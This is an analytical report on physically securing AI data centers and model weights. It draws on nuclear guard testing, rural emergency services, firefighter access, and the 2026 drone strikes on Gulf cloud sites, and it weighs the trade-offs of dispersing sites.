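Since 1991 the NRC has tested reactor guards with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, in which a team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat. After 2001 it began holding them every three years instead of every eight.

In April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028 and have plant owners run them instead, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still choose the target and observe, but the owner will help plan the attack. Inspectors will spend 149 to 170 hours a year on the exercises, down from 287, and will no longer label the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that owners know their plants best and would make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides learn more when neither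 is trying to win.

He may be right about realism, but an owner also benefits from an easy test. A month after the Y-12 break-in, Energy Department inspectors came to test the guards, and one of them found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted contractors' testimony that no one had intended to, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). In 2004 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had already reported that two members of Y-12's guard force saw computer simulations of a test's scenarios in advance. The office had also heard of similar problems going back to the mid-1980s.

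### What a remote site adds

Remote land has some security advantages. The most obvious is stand-off distance, the space between a target and the nearest point an attacker can freely reach. The blast from a vehicle bomb weakens quickly with distance. By the usual engineering rule, moving the fence twice as far away protects a wall about as well as cutting the bomb to an eighth of its size. A large plot can also put the transformers out of a rifle's range, which would have prevented attacks like those at Metcalf and in Moore County, but the power lines still have to cross the fence and remain exposed outside it.

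A longer distance between the fence and the building also gives guards more time to respond. If the 1,845 acres that Stokes County rezoned were a square, the fence around them would be 6.8 miles long, the same length as Pelindaba's. A building in the middle would be 0.85 miles from the nearest part of the fence, or about 17 minutes on foot. On the 224 acres of an average data center, the walk would take about six minutes. The intruders at Pelindaba had to walk almost as far as they would on the Stokes County site, but the guards didn't use the time. A vehicle would cover the 0.85 miles in two or three minutes unless ditches or barriers slowed it down.

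Clear sight lines help guards use that time, but empty land doesn't always provide them. The intruders at Pelindaba crossed the fence at the bottom of a ravine, where guards driving along the perimeter road above could not see them. A developer in wooded hills has to pay for clearing and grading to get the view that flat desert offers for free.

The best argument for remote sites may be that few people have an innocent reason to be near them. Guards can't investigate all of the hundreds of strangers who pass a fence in a city every day, but they can check on a car parked at 3 a.m. on a private road ten miles from the nearest town. A South African diplomat made a related point about Pelindaba, suggesting that burglars on the busy road outside might have seen the gates and guessed that there was something valuable behind them.

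But workers inside the fence can make intruders harder to spot. Y-12's guards mistook intruders for workers because unannounced night work was normal there. A campus that keeps building while its first halls run will have the same problem every night. It keeps the advantage of an empty site only if the guards have an accurate list of who should be working where.

### What a private AI campus could copy

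Money isn't the main obstacle. The campus with 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example uses about $1.75 billion worth of machine time a year. Keeping ten armed guards on duty around the clock would cost $5 million a year, or 0.3% of that. Even Y-12's $150 million security budget would be less than 9%.

The legal powers of nuclear guards are harder for data centers to copy. In most American states, a private guard may order trespassers to leave and can often detain them, but may use deadly force mainly to protect people from death or serious injury. Texas law sometimes also allows deadly force to stop theft or serious property damage at night. A guard who sees an unarmed thief leaving with a drive of model weights can therefore block the way and call the sheriff, but in most places could not lawfully shoot.

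Nuclear plants also employ private guards, and state law largely governs when they may shoot. But the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC authorize them to carry weapons that would otherwise be illegal, including machine guns, and the NRC adopted a rule for this in 2023. The Energy Department's guards can also make arrests under federal law. Guards at an AI campus have neither power unless Congress grants it, so the campus should rely more on locks, barriers and encryption than on its guards defeating attackers by force. Abroad, the host state decides whether a foreign company's guards may be armed.

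No agency is responsible for writing a design basis threat for AI campuses. RAND's five classes of attacker are the nearest public substitute, but they describe an attacker's staff, time and budget and don't specify how many armed people guards should expect. A developer could write its own, but it lacks access to government intelligence and would be tempted to describe an attacker it can already stop. Copying the nuclear version would leave out foreign governments, which developers of frontier models have most reason to fear. The government would have to say which attacks a company must stop alone and how quickly federal forces would help with the rest.

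Testing a campus's guards isn't required either. A developer can hire a team to attempt a break-in, and a large customer or an insurer could ask to see the results. Y-12's history suggests that the testers should not report to the managers who run the guard force, and that the guards should not know the date. The test should also continue past the first alarm, since the May 2012 review of Y-12 stopped there and missed the problem.

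### AI data centers on federal land

A developer could avoid some of these problems by building where a federal guard force already works, and the Energy Department is offering land at several of its nuclear sites. In July 2026 it chose the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management to build a $100 billion data center complex, with its own gas power plant and batteries, at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to the Associated Press story *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). In March the department had announced a similar project at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio.

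Also in July, the department's nuclear weapons agency picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for an AI data center at Savannah River in South Carolina, which would have 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Plans for Oak Ridge, where Y-12 stands, have stalled. The department promoted two sites there in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had asked for, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Air Force invited companies in October 2025 to lease land for data centers on five of its bases.

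A data center on federal land would not necessarily get federal guards. The heavily armed forces that GAO described protect weapons-grade material, whereas Paducah and Portsmouth are old plants that the department is cleaning up and dismantling. Savannah River still does weapons work and is better protected. Even there, the guards' job is to protect the government's material, so Amentum's lease would have to specify whether they must also respond to an alarm at a private data center, and who would pay. A tenant would at least have trained, armed people nearby, in a place where the FBI already watches for foreign spies.

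The arrangement could also make the nuclear sites less safe. The Paducah project will create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Screening that many temporary workers is difficult even for a weapons plant. In 2005 the department's Inspector General found that 16 foreign construction workers with false documents had entered the Y-12 site more than once. The department could reduce the danger by giving a data center its own entrance and fence, but the tenant would then be farther from the guards it hoped to benefit from.

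## Fire crews and police at data centers in small US communities

The first outsiders to reach an emergency at an AI campus will usually be local firefighters or paramedics. Guards have to let them in quickly, even though nobody at the company has vetted them. Fire chiefs in two townships near Columbus, Ohio, have complained publicly about how Amazon and its power supplier handle this. These are mild examples, because both townships are suburban and have other fire departments close by. Some rural counties have much bigger campuses and far less help nearby.

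### The fire in Jerome Township, Ohio

On the morning of April 17, 2025, a heating and cooling unit caught fire inside an Amazon data center under construction in Jerome Township, an outer suburb northwest of Columbus. Five people inhaled smoke and one went to a hospital, according to *Workers take in smoke in Amazon site fire* (Meddles, 2025). By September the damage estimate was $50 million. *Data sinners* (Meddles, 2025) also reported that ten other fire departments sent crews, and that responders stayed for 36 hours and encountered delays, trouble getting in and several safety violations. WYSU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* says they stayed "upwards of 30 hours".

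The township's crews answered 84 emergency calls at two Amazon sites in about four years, an average of roughly ten a year per site. They say security guards meet them at the entrance and can make them wait up to an hour for Amazon to authorize entry. Wilkins reports both claims in *First Responders Are Being Overwhelmed by Data Center Fires*, citing the Columbus Dispatch.

The longest reported wait was an hour. The average could be much shorter, and it isn't clear how many of the 84 calls were fires. Most of the complaints come from Fire Chief Douglas Stewart and his department. Wezlynn Davis, an elected township trustee, has also raised safety concerns, but nobody outside the department seems to have confirmed the waits. Stewart and the trustees have fallen out since the fire. The trustees gave him a written reprimand in a split vote, then announced new disciplinary charges against him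 in September 2026, according to the Marysville Journal-Tribune's *Jerome fire chief disciplined by board of trustees*. None of this shows that he is wrong about the waits, but an independent record of arrival and entry times would be better evidence.

On September 3, 2025, the trustees unanimously halted new data centers for nine months, which affected up to four projects. Besides safety, Davis cited noise, the small number of jobs and the ten-year tax breaks that the county had given Amazon. Amazon told WYSU that it was surprised, valued its partnership with the township, was spending millions of dollars on reducing noise and had paid $1.1 million in property taxes in the county in 2024. Amazon did not address the waits in its statement. The pause may not have stopped much, since the township approved data center permits after it began, according to a Dispatch report cited by WYSU (2026).

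If the waits at the gate are as long as the firefighters say, they matter more than the distance to the fire station. A crew that waits an hour at the gate gains little from a station five minutes away instead of fifteen. The police at Metcalf had a similar problem when they found the substation's gates locked.

### Power plant plans that firefighters could not keep

In nearby Norwich Township, the dispute is over access to emergency plans. The utility American Electric Power (AEP) is building a 73-megawatt power plant next to an Amazon data center in the suburb of Hilliard. The plant's 228 fuel cells will make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction. The township's firefighters would respond to an accident at the plant, but their chief, David Baird, had not been allowed to see or help write the emergency plans, according to Staver (2026), in *‘Trade secrets’ limit Ohio first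 responders’ access to Amazon data center*.

A change in state law took Baird out of the process. AEP first applied to Hilliard for zoning approval, a review that would have let him comment on hydrants, access gates and emergency shut-off valves. But in 2025 Ohio passed House Bill 15, which gave the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state agency, authority over private power projects above 50 megawatts. The board approved the plant in September 2025. AEP withdrew its local application in October and said no further review was necessary.

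Baird and a trustee, Brian Rothenberg, say an AEP employee later brought paper copies of the site plans to a meeting, gave them 20 minutes to read, and then took the copies back because the plans contained trade secrets. AEP did not answer questions about that meeting. It said it had met with local officials several times, that fuel cell fires were rare, and that it would give firefighters training and emergency information as its approval required.

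Twenty minutes is hardly enough time to prepare for a gas leak. Gas companies add a chemical that makes natural gas smell, but fuel cells need gas without it, so a leak after the chemical is removed could be odorless. Local officials asked for air monitors around the site, and AEP replied that its permit did not require them.

The risk of sabotage gives AEP a reasonable argument for secrecy, although the company cited trade secrets instead. A map of shut-off valves would help a saboteur as well as a fire crew, and a township's documents are often open to anyone who asks. Baird and Rothenberg asked lawmakers to make companies share detailed plans with first responders and to exempt those plans from public records requests. Kent Smith, a Democratic state senator, called the request more than reasonable but did not expect a change before the November 2026 election.

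Norwich's problem is likely to recur. Ohio had one private power plant of this kind before the law, and developers have since proposed or won approval for about 2,000 megawatts of capacity. Almost any on-site plant large enough to run an AI campus would exceed the 50-megawatt threshold.

### How a fire undoes access control

A data center protects its machines by controlling who gets near them, and a fire disrupts nearly all of those controls. Doors on escape routes have to open to let people out. The staff leave, including those who normally enforce the two-person rule. Smoke blocks the cameras' view, and cutting the power to protect firefighters from electrocution may also turn off sensors. Firefighters the staff don't know then enter in masks and helmets, carrying tools for breaking down doors. In Jerome Township, they came from eleven departments. Investigators, insurers and repair crews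 follow over the next days and weeks.

An intruder or a dishonest employee could copy a drive or hide a device during that confusion. No public report seems to describe this happening at an American data center, but a guard could still reasonably hesitate to let in a truckload of strangers.

Keeping responders out is also dangerous. *Data centers are booming* (2025), an article by the main North American firefighters' union, IAFF, says that serious data center fires are rare, partly because the buildings have good sprinklers and sensors. It also describes the 2021 fire at the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg, which destroyed a building even though firefighters came quickly. Several customers lost all their data. Medical calls leave even less time, since a technician in cardiac arrest may die within minutes.

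A data center operator has little legal basis for refusing entry to firefighters during a fire. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, and that officials may stay for a reasonable time afterward to find the cause. The operator therefore has to plan for unvetted people entering its most sensitive rooms.

### Letting firefighters in without giving up the weights

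The best protection during a fire is to make the machines useless to anyone who takes them. The operator can do this by switching them off, if it has encrypted the storage drives and keeps the keys where no one in the building can get them. Guards could then open the gate immediately, because they would no longer be the last defense for the weights.

Shutting down the affected machines before the crew enters costs money, though. In the earlier example of a campus with 100,000 accelerators, stopping the whole campus for two hours would waste $400,000 of machine time, plus about $100,000 of work done since the last checkpoint. Ten such stops a year, the rate of calls at each Amazon site in Jerome Township, would cost $5 million, about as much as keeping ten armed guards on duty. The real figure should be much lower, because a fire in one hall doesn't require shutting down the others, and no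 shutdown is needed for a call such as an injury in the parking lot.

Encryption does not stop someone from planting a device or damaging equipment, so the operator still needs to know who came in. The operator can vet the firefighters at the nearest stations in advance and give them badges. This works for the first crew to arrive but not for ten more departments, and volunteer departments may change members often. Escorts can accompany the rest. IAFF recommends escorts for the firefighters' sake too, because the buildings are so large that a crew can get lost or waste time walking back to its truck for a tool. But if eleven departments each sent two teams into a building, they would need 22 escorts, and a data center may not have that many employees on site at night.

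Joint drills and site tours cost little. Jasen Dodson, a firefighter who helped write a data center response manual for Northern Virginia, suggests touring the buildings, meeting the security staff and engineers, and learning in advance whether the site has lithium-ion batteries, which can explode. His county, Loudoun, has the densest cluster of data centers in North America, and the fires in them had all been small electrical ones. In Red Oak, Texas, the fire department appointed someone to prepare for three large data centers before any of them opened.

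The most remote campuses could also employ their own firefighters, as many refineries and airports do. Keeping four on duty around the clock would take about 20 employees, which would cost $2 million a year at $100,000 each. The operator could vet them like any other staff, and they could respond to a fire within minutes and guide the local crews when they arrive. Four people can't fight a large battery fire, so the campus would still need the local fire service.

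After a fire, someone has to count the drives and search the rooms for hidden devices before the machines restart. RAND's SL3 already includes such sweeps, but the operator should add one after a fire, even if every visitor had a badge.

### Two rural hosts

FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of fire chiefs expected data centers to change their department's planning. *Data center plans spark concern for Central Texas fire department* (Belefanti, 2026) reports that the volunteer department in Abbott, Texas, says it is not prepared for data centers in its area.

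Shackelford County, Texas, has just over 3,000 people, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Vantage to Build Frontier in Texas* (2025). The developer Vantage is building ten data centers there as part of an expansion by OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Richland Parish, Louisiana, has about 20,000 people and hosts Hyperion, which Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* calls Meta's largest AI training cluster. The table compares the two.

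| | Shackelford County | Richland Parish |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1.4 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
| Construction workers | Up to 6,500 at the peak | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs | 250 | 1,000 |
| Local fire service | Volunteer departments | Includes the Holly Ridge Fire Protection District, near the site |
| Developer's support for emergency services | Help for volunteer fire departments, plus $10 million a year that the county can spend as it likes | Funding for new equipment for the sheriff and the fire district |

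At the peak of construction, the Texas site could have more than two workers for every resident of the county. Local services will probably be under the most strain then, because a construction site has thousands more people than a finished data center and may not have working sprinklers yet. The fire in Jerome Township started in an unfinished building.

In January 2026, Shackelford County's commissioners let Vantage postpone required fire training until the buildings were complete, which was expected by September 30, according to The Albany News' *Traffic continues to overwhelm rural roads*. Training in a finished building is more realistic, but the delay left volunteer firefighters without it during most of a year of heavy construction. The county was under a burn ban at the time because of drought. The previous year, Albany's fire chief had asked to borrow county equipment to cut a firebreak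 around the town.

### How many deputies, and how far away

No public source seems to give the number of deputies on duty or their usual response time in either place. *The Rural Texas Sheriff*, a study from Southern Methodist University, quotes someone who works with sheriffs as saying that many counties have only one deputy out at a time.

Shackelford County covers a little over 900 square miles. If it were a square with one deputy on patrol who could be anywhere in it, the deputy would be an average of nearly 16 miles in a straight line from a randomly chosen site. The drive might be 20 miles, which would take 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour, if the deputy is free. If barriers delay intruders for ten minutes, as in the earlier example, a 20-minute response has only about a 6% chance of interrupting them.

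The deputy may well be busy, partly because of the campus. Shackelford's commissioners closed two county roads to through traffic, and deputies enforce the closures by asking drivers for proof that they live there. In Louisiana, police recorded 64 crashes on the roads around Meta's site between January and mid-September 2025, compared with nine in all of 2024, according to Governing's *Rural Louisiana Roadways Fractured by Data Center Boom* (2025). The monthly rate rose about tenfold. After one head-on collision between dump trucks, a helicopter had to land behind an elementary school to pick up a driver.

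In one of the crash reports, the driver of an 18-wheeler told a deputy that he had never had a driver's license. Truck drivers at an early construction site don't get near model weights, but contractors will also supply many of the people who install the machines. A contractor that fails to check whether its drivers can legally drive is unlikely to have looked closely at anyone's background.

Money could solve much of this. Shackelford County's entire budget for 2026 is $5.1 million, according to The Albany News' *Commissioners approve $5.1M budget for 2026*. When the commissioners adopted it, a deputy asked whether the sheriff's office could have a $40,000 payment the county had received for a land easement, but the commissioners kept it in the general fund for the time being. Vantage's $10 million a year would nearly triple the budget. Keeping one more deputy on patrol around the clock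 takes about five employees, which at $100,000 each would be $500,000 a year, or 5% of Vantage's payment.

Small communities may find it harder to hire emergency workers than to pay for them. Meta (2026) quotes the owner of a bus company whose drivers at the Louisiana site mostly earn over $80,000, in a region where the median income is $42,000. Such wages could tempt a deputy or a paramedic. Lucas reports in *Hospital Board Eyes Data Center Deal* that the Shackelford hospital district's ambulance service was still training two of its employees as paramedics in July 2026 and waiting for a state grant to buy an ambulance.

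### What local officials can demand

Rural governments often have few rules they can use to make a developer prepare for emergencies. In August 2025, Richland Parish began looking for a firm to write a land use and zoning code, according to the West Monroe Chamber's *Richland Parish Issues RFP to Guide Growth* (2025). Meta had broken ground on its data center there eight months earlier, after negotiating with state officials and the utility Entergy under non-disclosure agreements. Richland Today reported that residents at a public meeting complained that they had too little information about emergency protections at the site.

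Texas counties have little power to block a project. Hood County's leaders rejected a pause on data centers after a state senator threatened legal action, according to The Texas Tribune. Arauz Peña (2026) reports in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* that developers have also brought legal challenges against communities that tried to slow construction.

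A county has some leverage because it can still refuse a tax break. Shackelford's commissioners obtained the fire support and the annual payments by negotiating a ten-year tax abatement with Vantage, according to The Albany News' *Data center plans move forward in Shackelford County* (2025). In Jack County, Texas, a developer offered $1.5 million for emergency services, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. A county could also use tax negotiations to require joint drills, a limit on how long emergency crews wait at the gate, and a copy of the site plans for the fire chief. But an agreement protects residents only if the county enforces it, and Shackelford put off the training within months.

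Tax breaks can also leave emergency services with more work and less money. Baird says data centers in Hilliard have diverted about $2 million from Norwich Township's emergency services since construction of the first campus began around 2015.

Secrecy during negotiations makes planning harder because a fire chief can't prepare for a building he doesn't know about. When the developer of a second campus approached Shackelford's hospital district in 2026, the committee handling the talks refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The talks continued anyway, so the developer evidently didn't need one. An operator has good reason to keep the layout of its server halls secret, but much less reason to hide the number of workers or the type of batteries from the crews who would have to rescue those workers.

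### Threats and arrests in 2026

Local police also have to deal with anger over data centers. In January 2026, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident accused of threatening to shoot city officials or contractors over a proposed data center, according to Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026). In April, deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a man over alleged online threats to a developer, KPBS (2026) reported. The same month, someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note on his doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to Moneywise.

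The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies political violence, found that online discussion of data centers surged in April and stayed higher afterward. Its count includes ordinary opposition as well as explicit threats, so it does not measure how many people are dangerous. A study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that grievances were shifting from company executives to local officials, according to the Miami Herald. A police intelligence bulletin in Philadelphia warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers, but said authorities had no specific information about plans to do so there. The bulletin is quoted in The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, an opinion column critical of the warning.

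So far, reported threats have mostly been against people who approve or build data centers, and seldom against the sites themselves. These threats can still weaken a campus's protection by drawing police away. In Utah, police stood guard outside a county commissioner's home after he received threats over a large project, according to Raw Story's *Red state official faces threats over project*. In a county with one deputy on patrol, guarding one house would take up the deputy's whole shift.

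Most of the people police have arrested at protests were not violent. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026) describes a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke for a few seconds too long at a meeting and a teacher in Kansas who clapped. But the police chief of Emporia, Kansas, said city leaders had received death threats, and the city moved its meetings online and dropped public comment, according to 404 Media's *City that arrested person for clapping at data center meeting*.

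Heavy-handed policing could still make a rural campus less safe by alienating its neighbors. They are the people most likely to notice a strange car at night, and some may be its volunteer firefighters or future technicians. Around a dozen people living near Meta's Louisiana site told reporters that neither the company nor any official had contacted them, even after some had filed complaints. Residents who have been ignored like this may not bother to report suspicious activity.

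## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it too. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes that had killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the day before. The UAE has well-funded police and fire services, which many rural American counties lack, but these services could not stop the drones.

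The three sites were ordinary cloud data centers, but AI campuses depend on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment and have more of it outdoors. The damage is therefore a good guide to what a drone could do to an AI campus, though the strikes are less informative about theft.

### The damage and the recovery

At about 4:30 p.m. local time, objects struck the first building and started a fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. AWS first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it began reporting trouble, according to The Stack. It then said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that the strikes had damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires had done more damage in some places.

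AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that are supposed to back one another up after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes defeated this arrangement by disabling two of the three UAE zones at once. Customers, including some government bodies (The National, 2026), had trouble with basic services such as computing, storage and databases. Banking, payments and ride-hailing were disrupted across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

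AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log for Bahrain, shows that on the morning of March 2 AWS expected recovery to take "many hours". About five hours later it expected "at least a day", and by that night it warned of a prolonged recovery in both Bahrain and the UAE. At the end of April it said the work would take months, and it had suspended billing in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports 37 disrupted services in the UAE alone, while Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports 31 in the two countries together.

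On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that the drones had hit first. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones. AWS had listed only one damaged facility there in early March, so later attacks probably caused some of the damage.

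The outage had lasted 198 days by then. In the earlier example of a campus with 100,000 accelerators, that much lost machine time would be worth about $950 million. The outage was also within the range of six months to a year that Gladstone AI gave for a cheap act of sabotage. It shows that a data center can be out of service for that long, but it doesn't confirm Gladstone AI's claim, since Iran attacked with military drones, apparently more than once, and AWS had to make repairs in a war zone.

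### Why guards and police could not help

At an illustrative speed of 115 miles an hour, a drone would cross the 0.85 miles from the fence to the middle of the Stokes County site in 27 seconds, while an intruder on foot would need about 17 minutes. In the interruption formula, the fence adds no delay against the drone, and only an air defense unit already on alert could respond in time.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the usual fences, cameras and entry controls are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground. An air attack can also hit easier targets than the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that destroying some of the chillers could take a data center completely offline. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that building more data centers in the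 Middle East might require missile defense.

US rules don't require the guards of a nuclear plant to defeat a foreign state, because that is the government's job. At a campus abroad, that job falls to the host state. A foreign developer can hire more guards, but it can't install interceptors without the host's permission, and it has no say in whether the host defends the campus or an airport first.

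### Were the data centers chosen as targets?

Iranian statements described the strikes on the data centers as deliberate. Kahn reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the Bahrain site was targeted to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, also claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military, according to Haranas. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise attributes the attacks to the data centers' military use. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude, but no outsider has established whether any of it ran at these three sites.

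Other evidence suggests that the data centers were hit as part of a wider barrage. bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran was attacking airports, ports and residential areas across the Gulf at the time. Fars's claim was about Bahrain, the one site that the drone missed. When the IRGC attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in April, it called this its "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). This wording suggests that the IRGC had not deliberately attacked Amazon the month before.

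However, two direct hits on one company's buildings are hard to attribute to chance. If 500 stray drones fell at random over 1,000 square kilometers, and each data center covered 0.05 square kilometers, the chance that drones hit both of two particular sites would be about 1 in 1,600. Real strays cluster around airports and ports, and some data centers are close to those, so the real chance could be higher, but Iran probably did aim at the UAE sites. The case that it aimed at the Bahrain site in March is weaker, because a government at war has an obvious reason to claim that it planned a lucky near miss.

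The attacks in April were clearly deliberate. The IRGC threatened American technology firms on March 31 and soon afterward claimed strikes on Amazon in Bahrain and on an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the Bahrain site (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026)). The IRGC later claimed to have destroyed the site's central infrastructure. AWS did not confirm this on its status page, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

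### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new plan

Iran next threatened a campus built for AI in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the 5-gigawatt campus, with a first data center of 1 gigawatt that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies, subject to US conditions on the chips.

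On April 3, an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of the campus. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, he threatened to strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran's target list included 29 technology sites in four countries, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited in the same article.

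The location of the campus was not public until September 11, when *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war. Secrecy was unlikely to protect the campus from a state with access to satellite images, because the construction covers ten square miles.

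Reuters also reported that the UAE was quietly changing the design. Four of its six anonymous sources said the government would now probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of one ten-square-mile campus. The sources mentioned underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam drones' signals. Two said officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

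The first phase was expected to stay where it was, with some added protection against air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review, without confirming or denying the redesign. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings were complete by December 8. They will provide 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the developer had begun testing the facility to prepare it for service and was preparing for the next phase. The developer was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman site fits a dispersed network, although the developer may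 have planned it before the war.

### Attacks on data centers in other wars

The March strikes were probably not the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a war, although Kahn reported a belief that they were. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles, as CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, points out in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). CEOBS also cites a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026.

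In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The attacks interfered with email, payments and navigation across Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The sites held three supercomputers with American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace. Days later Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

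These owners were not operating in a foreign country, and Yandex had Russia's air defenses to protect it. So a data center is in danger when it is within range of an enemy at war, whoever owns it. A remote county in Texas is about as far from that danger as a data center can get, but a campus in the Gulf will remain in range even if the fighting stops. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed, and insurance for such sites has become more expensive.

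Distance from a war protects a data center less against hired saboteurs than against military strikes. On October 18 someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, reportedly on Russia's orders. CEOBS thinks the real target was probably equipment for the satellite network Starlink. Ordinary police and guards can do something about an arsonist, so local capacity matters more in such cases.

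### One large site or several smaller ones

Spreading a campus over several sites limits what one strike can destroy, but every site then needs its own fence, guards, technicians and power supply. If a single ten-square-mile campus were a square, its fence would be 12.6 miles long. Five square sites of two square miles each would need 28.3 miles of fence for the same total area. (For square sites, the length grows with the square root of the number of sites.)

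The table compares the two layouts under three assumptions: each site has a 30% chance of being disabled in a war, each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen, and events at different sites are independent. These probabilities are invented for the comparison. Guards cost $5 million a year per site, as in the earlier nuclear example.

| | One site | Five sites with the same total capacity |
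|---|---|---|
| Length of fence | 12.6 miles | 28.3 miles |
| Ten armed guards on duty at each site | $5 million a year | $25 million a year |
| Chance of losing all capacity in the war | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance of losing at least one site | 30% | 83% |
| Average share of capacity lost | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that thieves steal the weights in a year, if every site has a copy | 2% | 9.6% |

Dispersal replaces a moderate chance of losing everything with a high chance of losing something. This does not reduce the average loss here, but it is worthwhile for a government that needs its services to keep running. If only a few enemy weapons can get through, dispersal also reduces the average loss, because each weapon destroys less.

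The 0.2% figure is too optimistic because an enemy that can reach one site can usually reach the others. AWS had spread its UAE region over three zones and lost two at once. Five sites inside one small country would give little protection against an enemy with hundreds of drones, and a backup on another continent would give much more.

Dispersal increases the risk of theft, since a thief needs to succeed at only one of the five sites. The extra guards would cost $20 million a year, less than 0.1% of what Stargate UAE costs to build. The increase in people with access to the weights is a more serious problem, because each site needs its own technicians and contractors, and the host country may have few experienced ones. Training one model across several sites would also require fast links between them, which would make it hard to strictly limit outgoing data.

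An operator can keep most of the benefit by using the sites for different purposes. One or two well-protected sites could hold the weights of the most capable models, and the rest could run older models or other customers' work. Reuters' sources described a similar arrangement for military data. A hall inside a mountain would suit the weights, since it might have only one or two entrances to guard. But its heat still has to get out, so some of the cooling equipment would probably remain exposed, along with the power lines.

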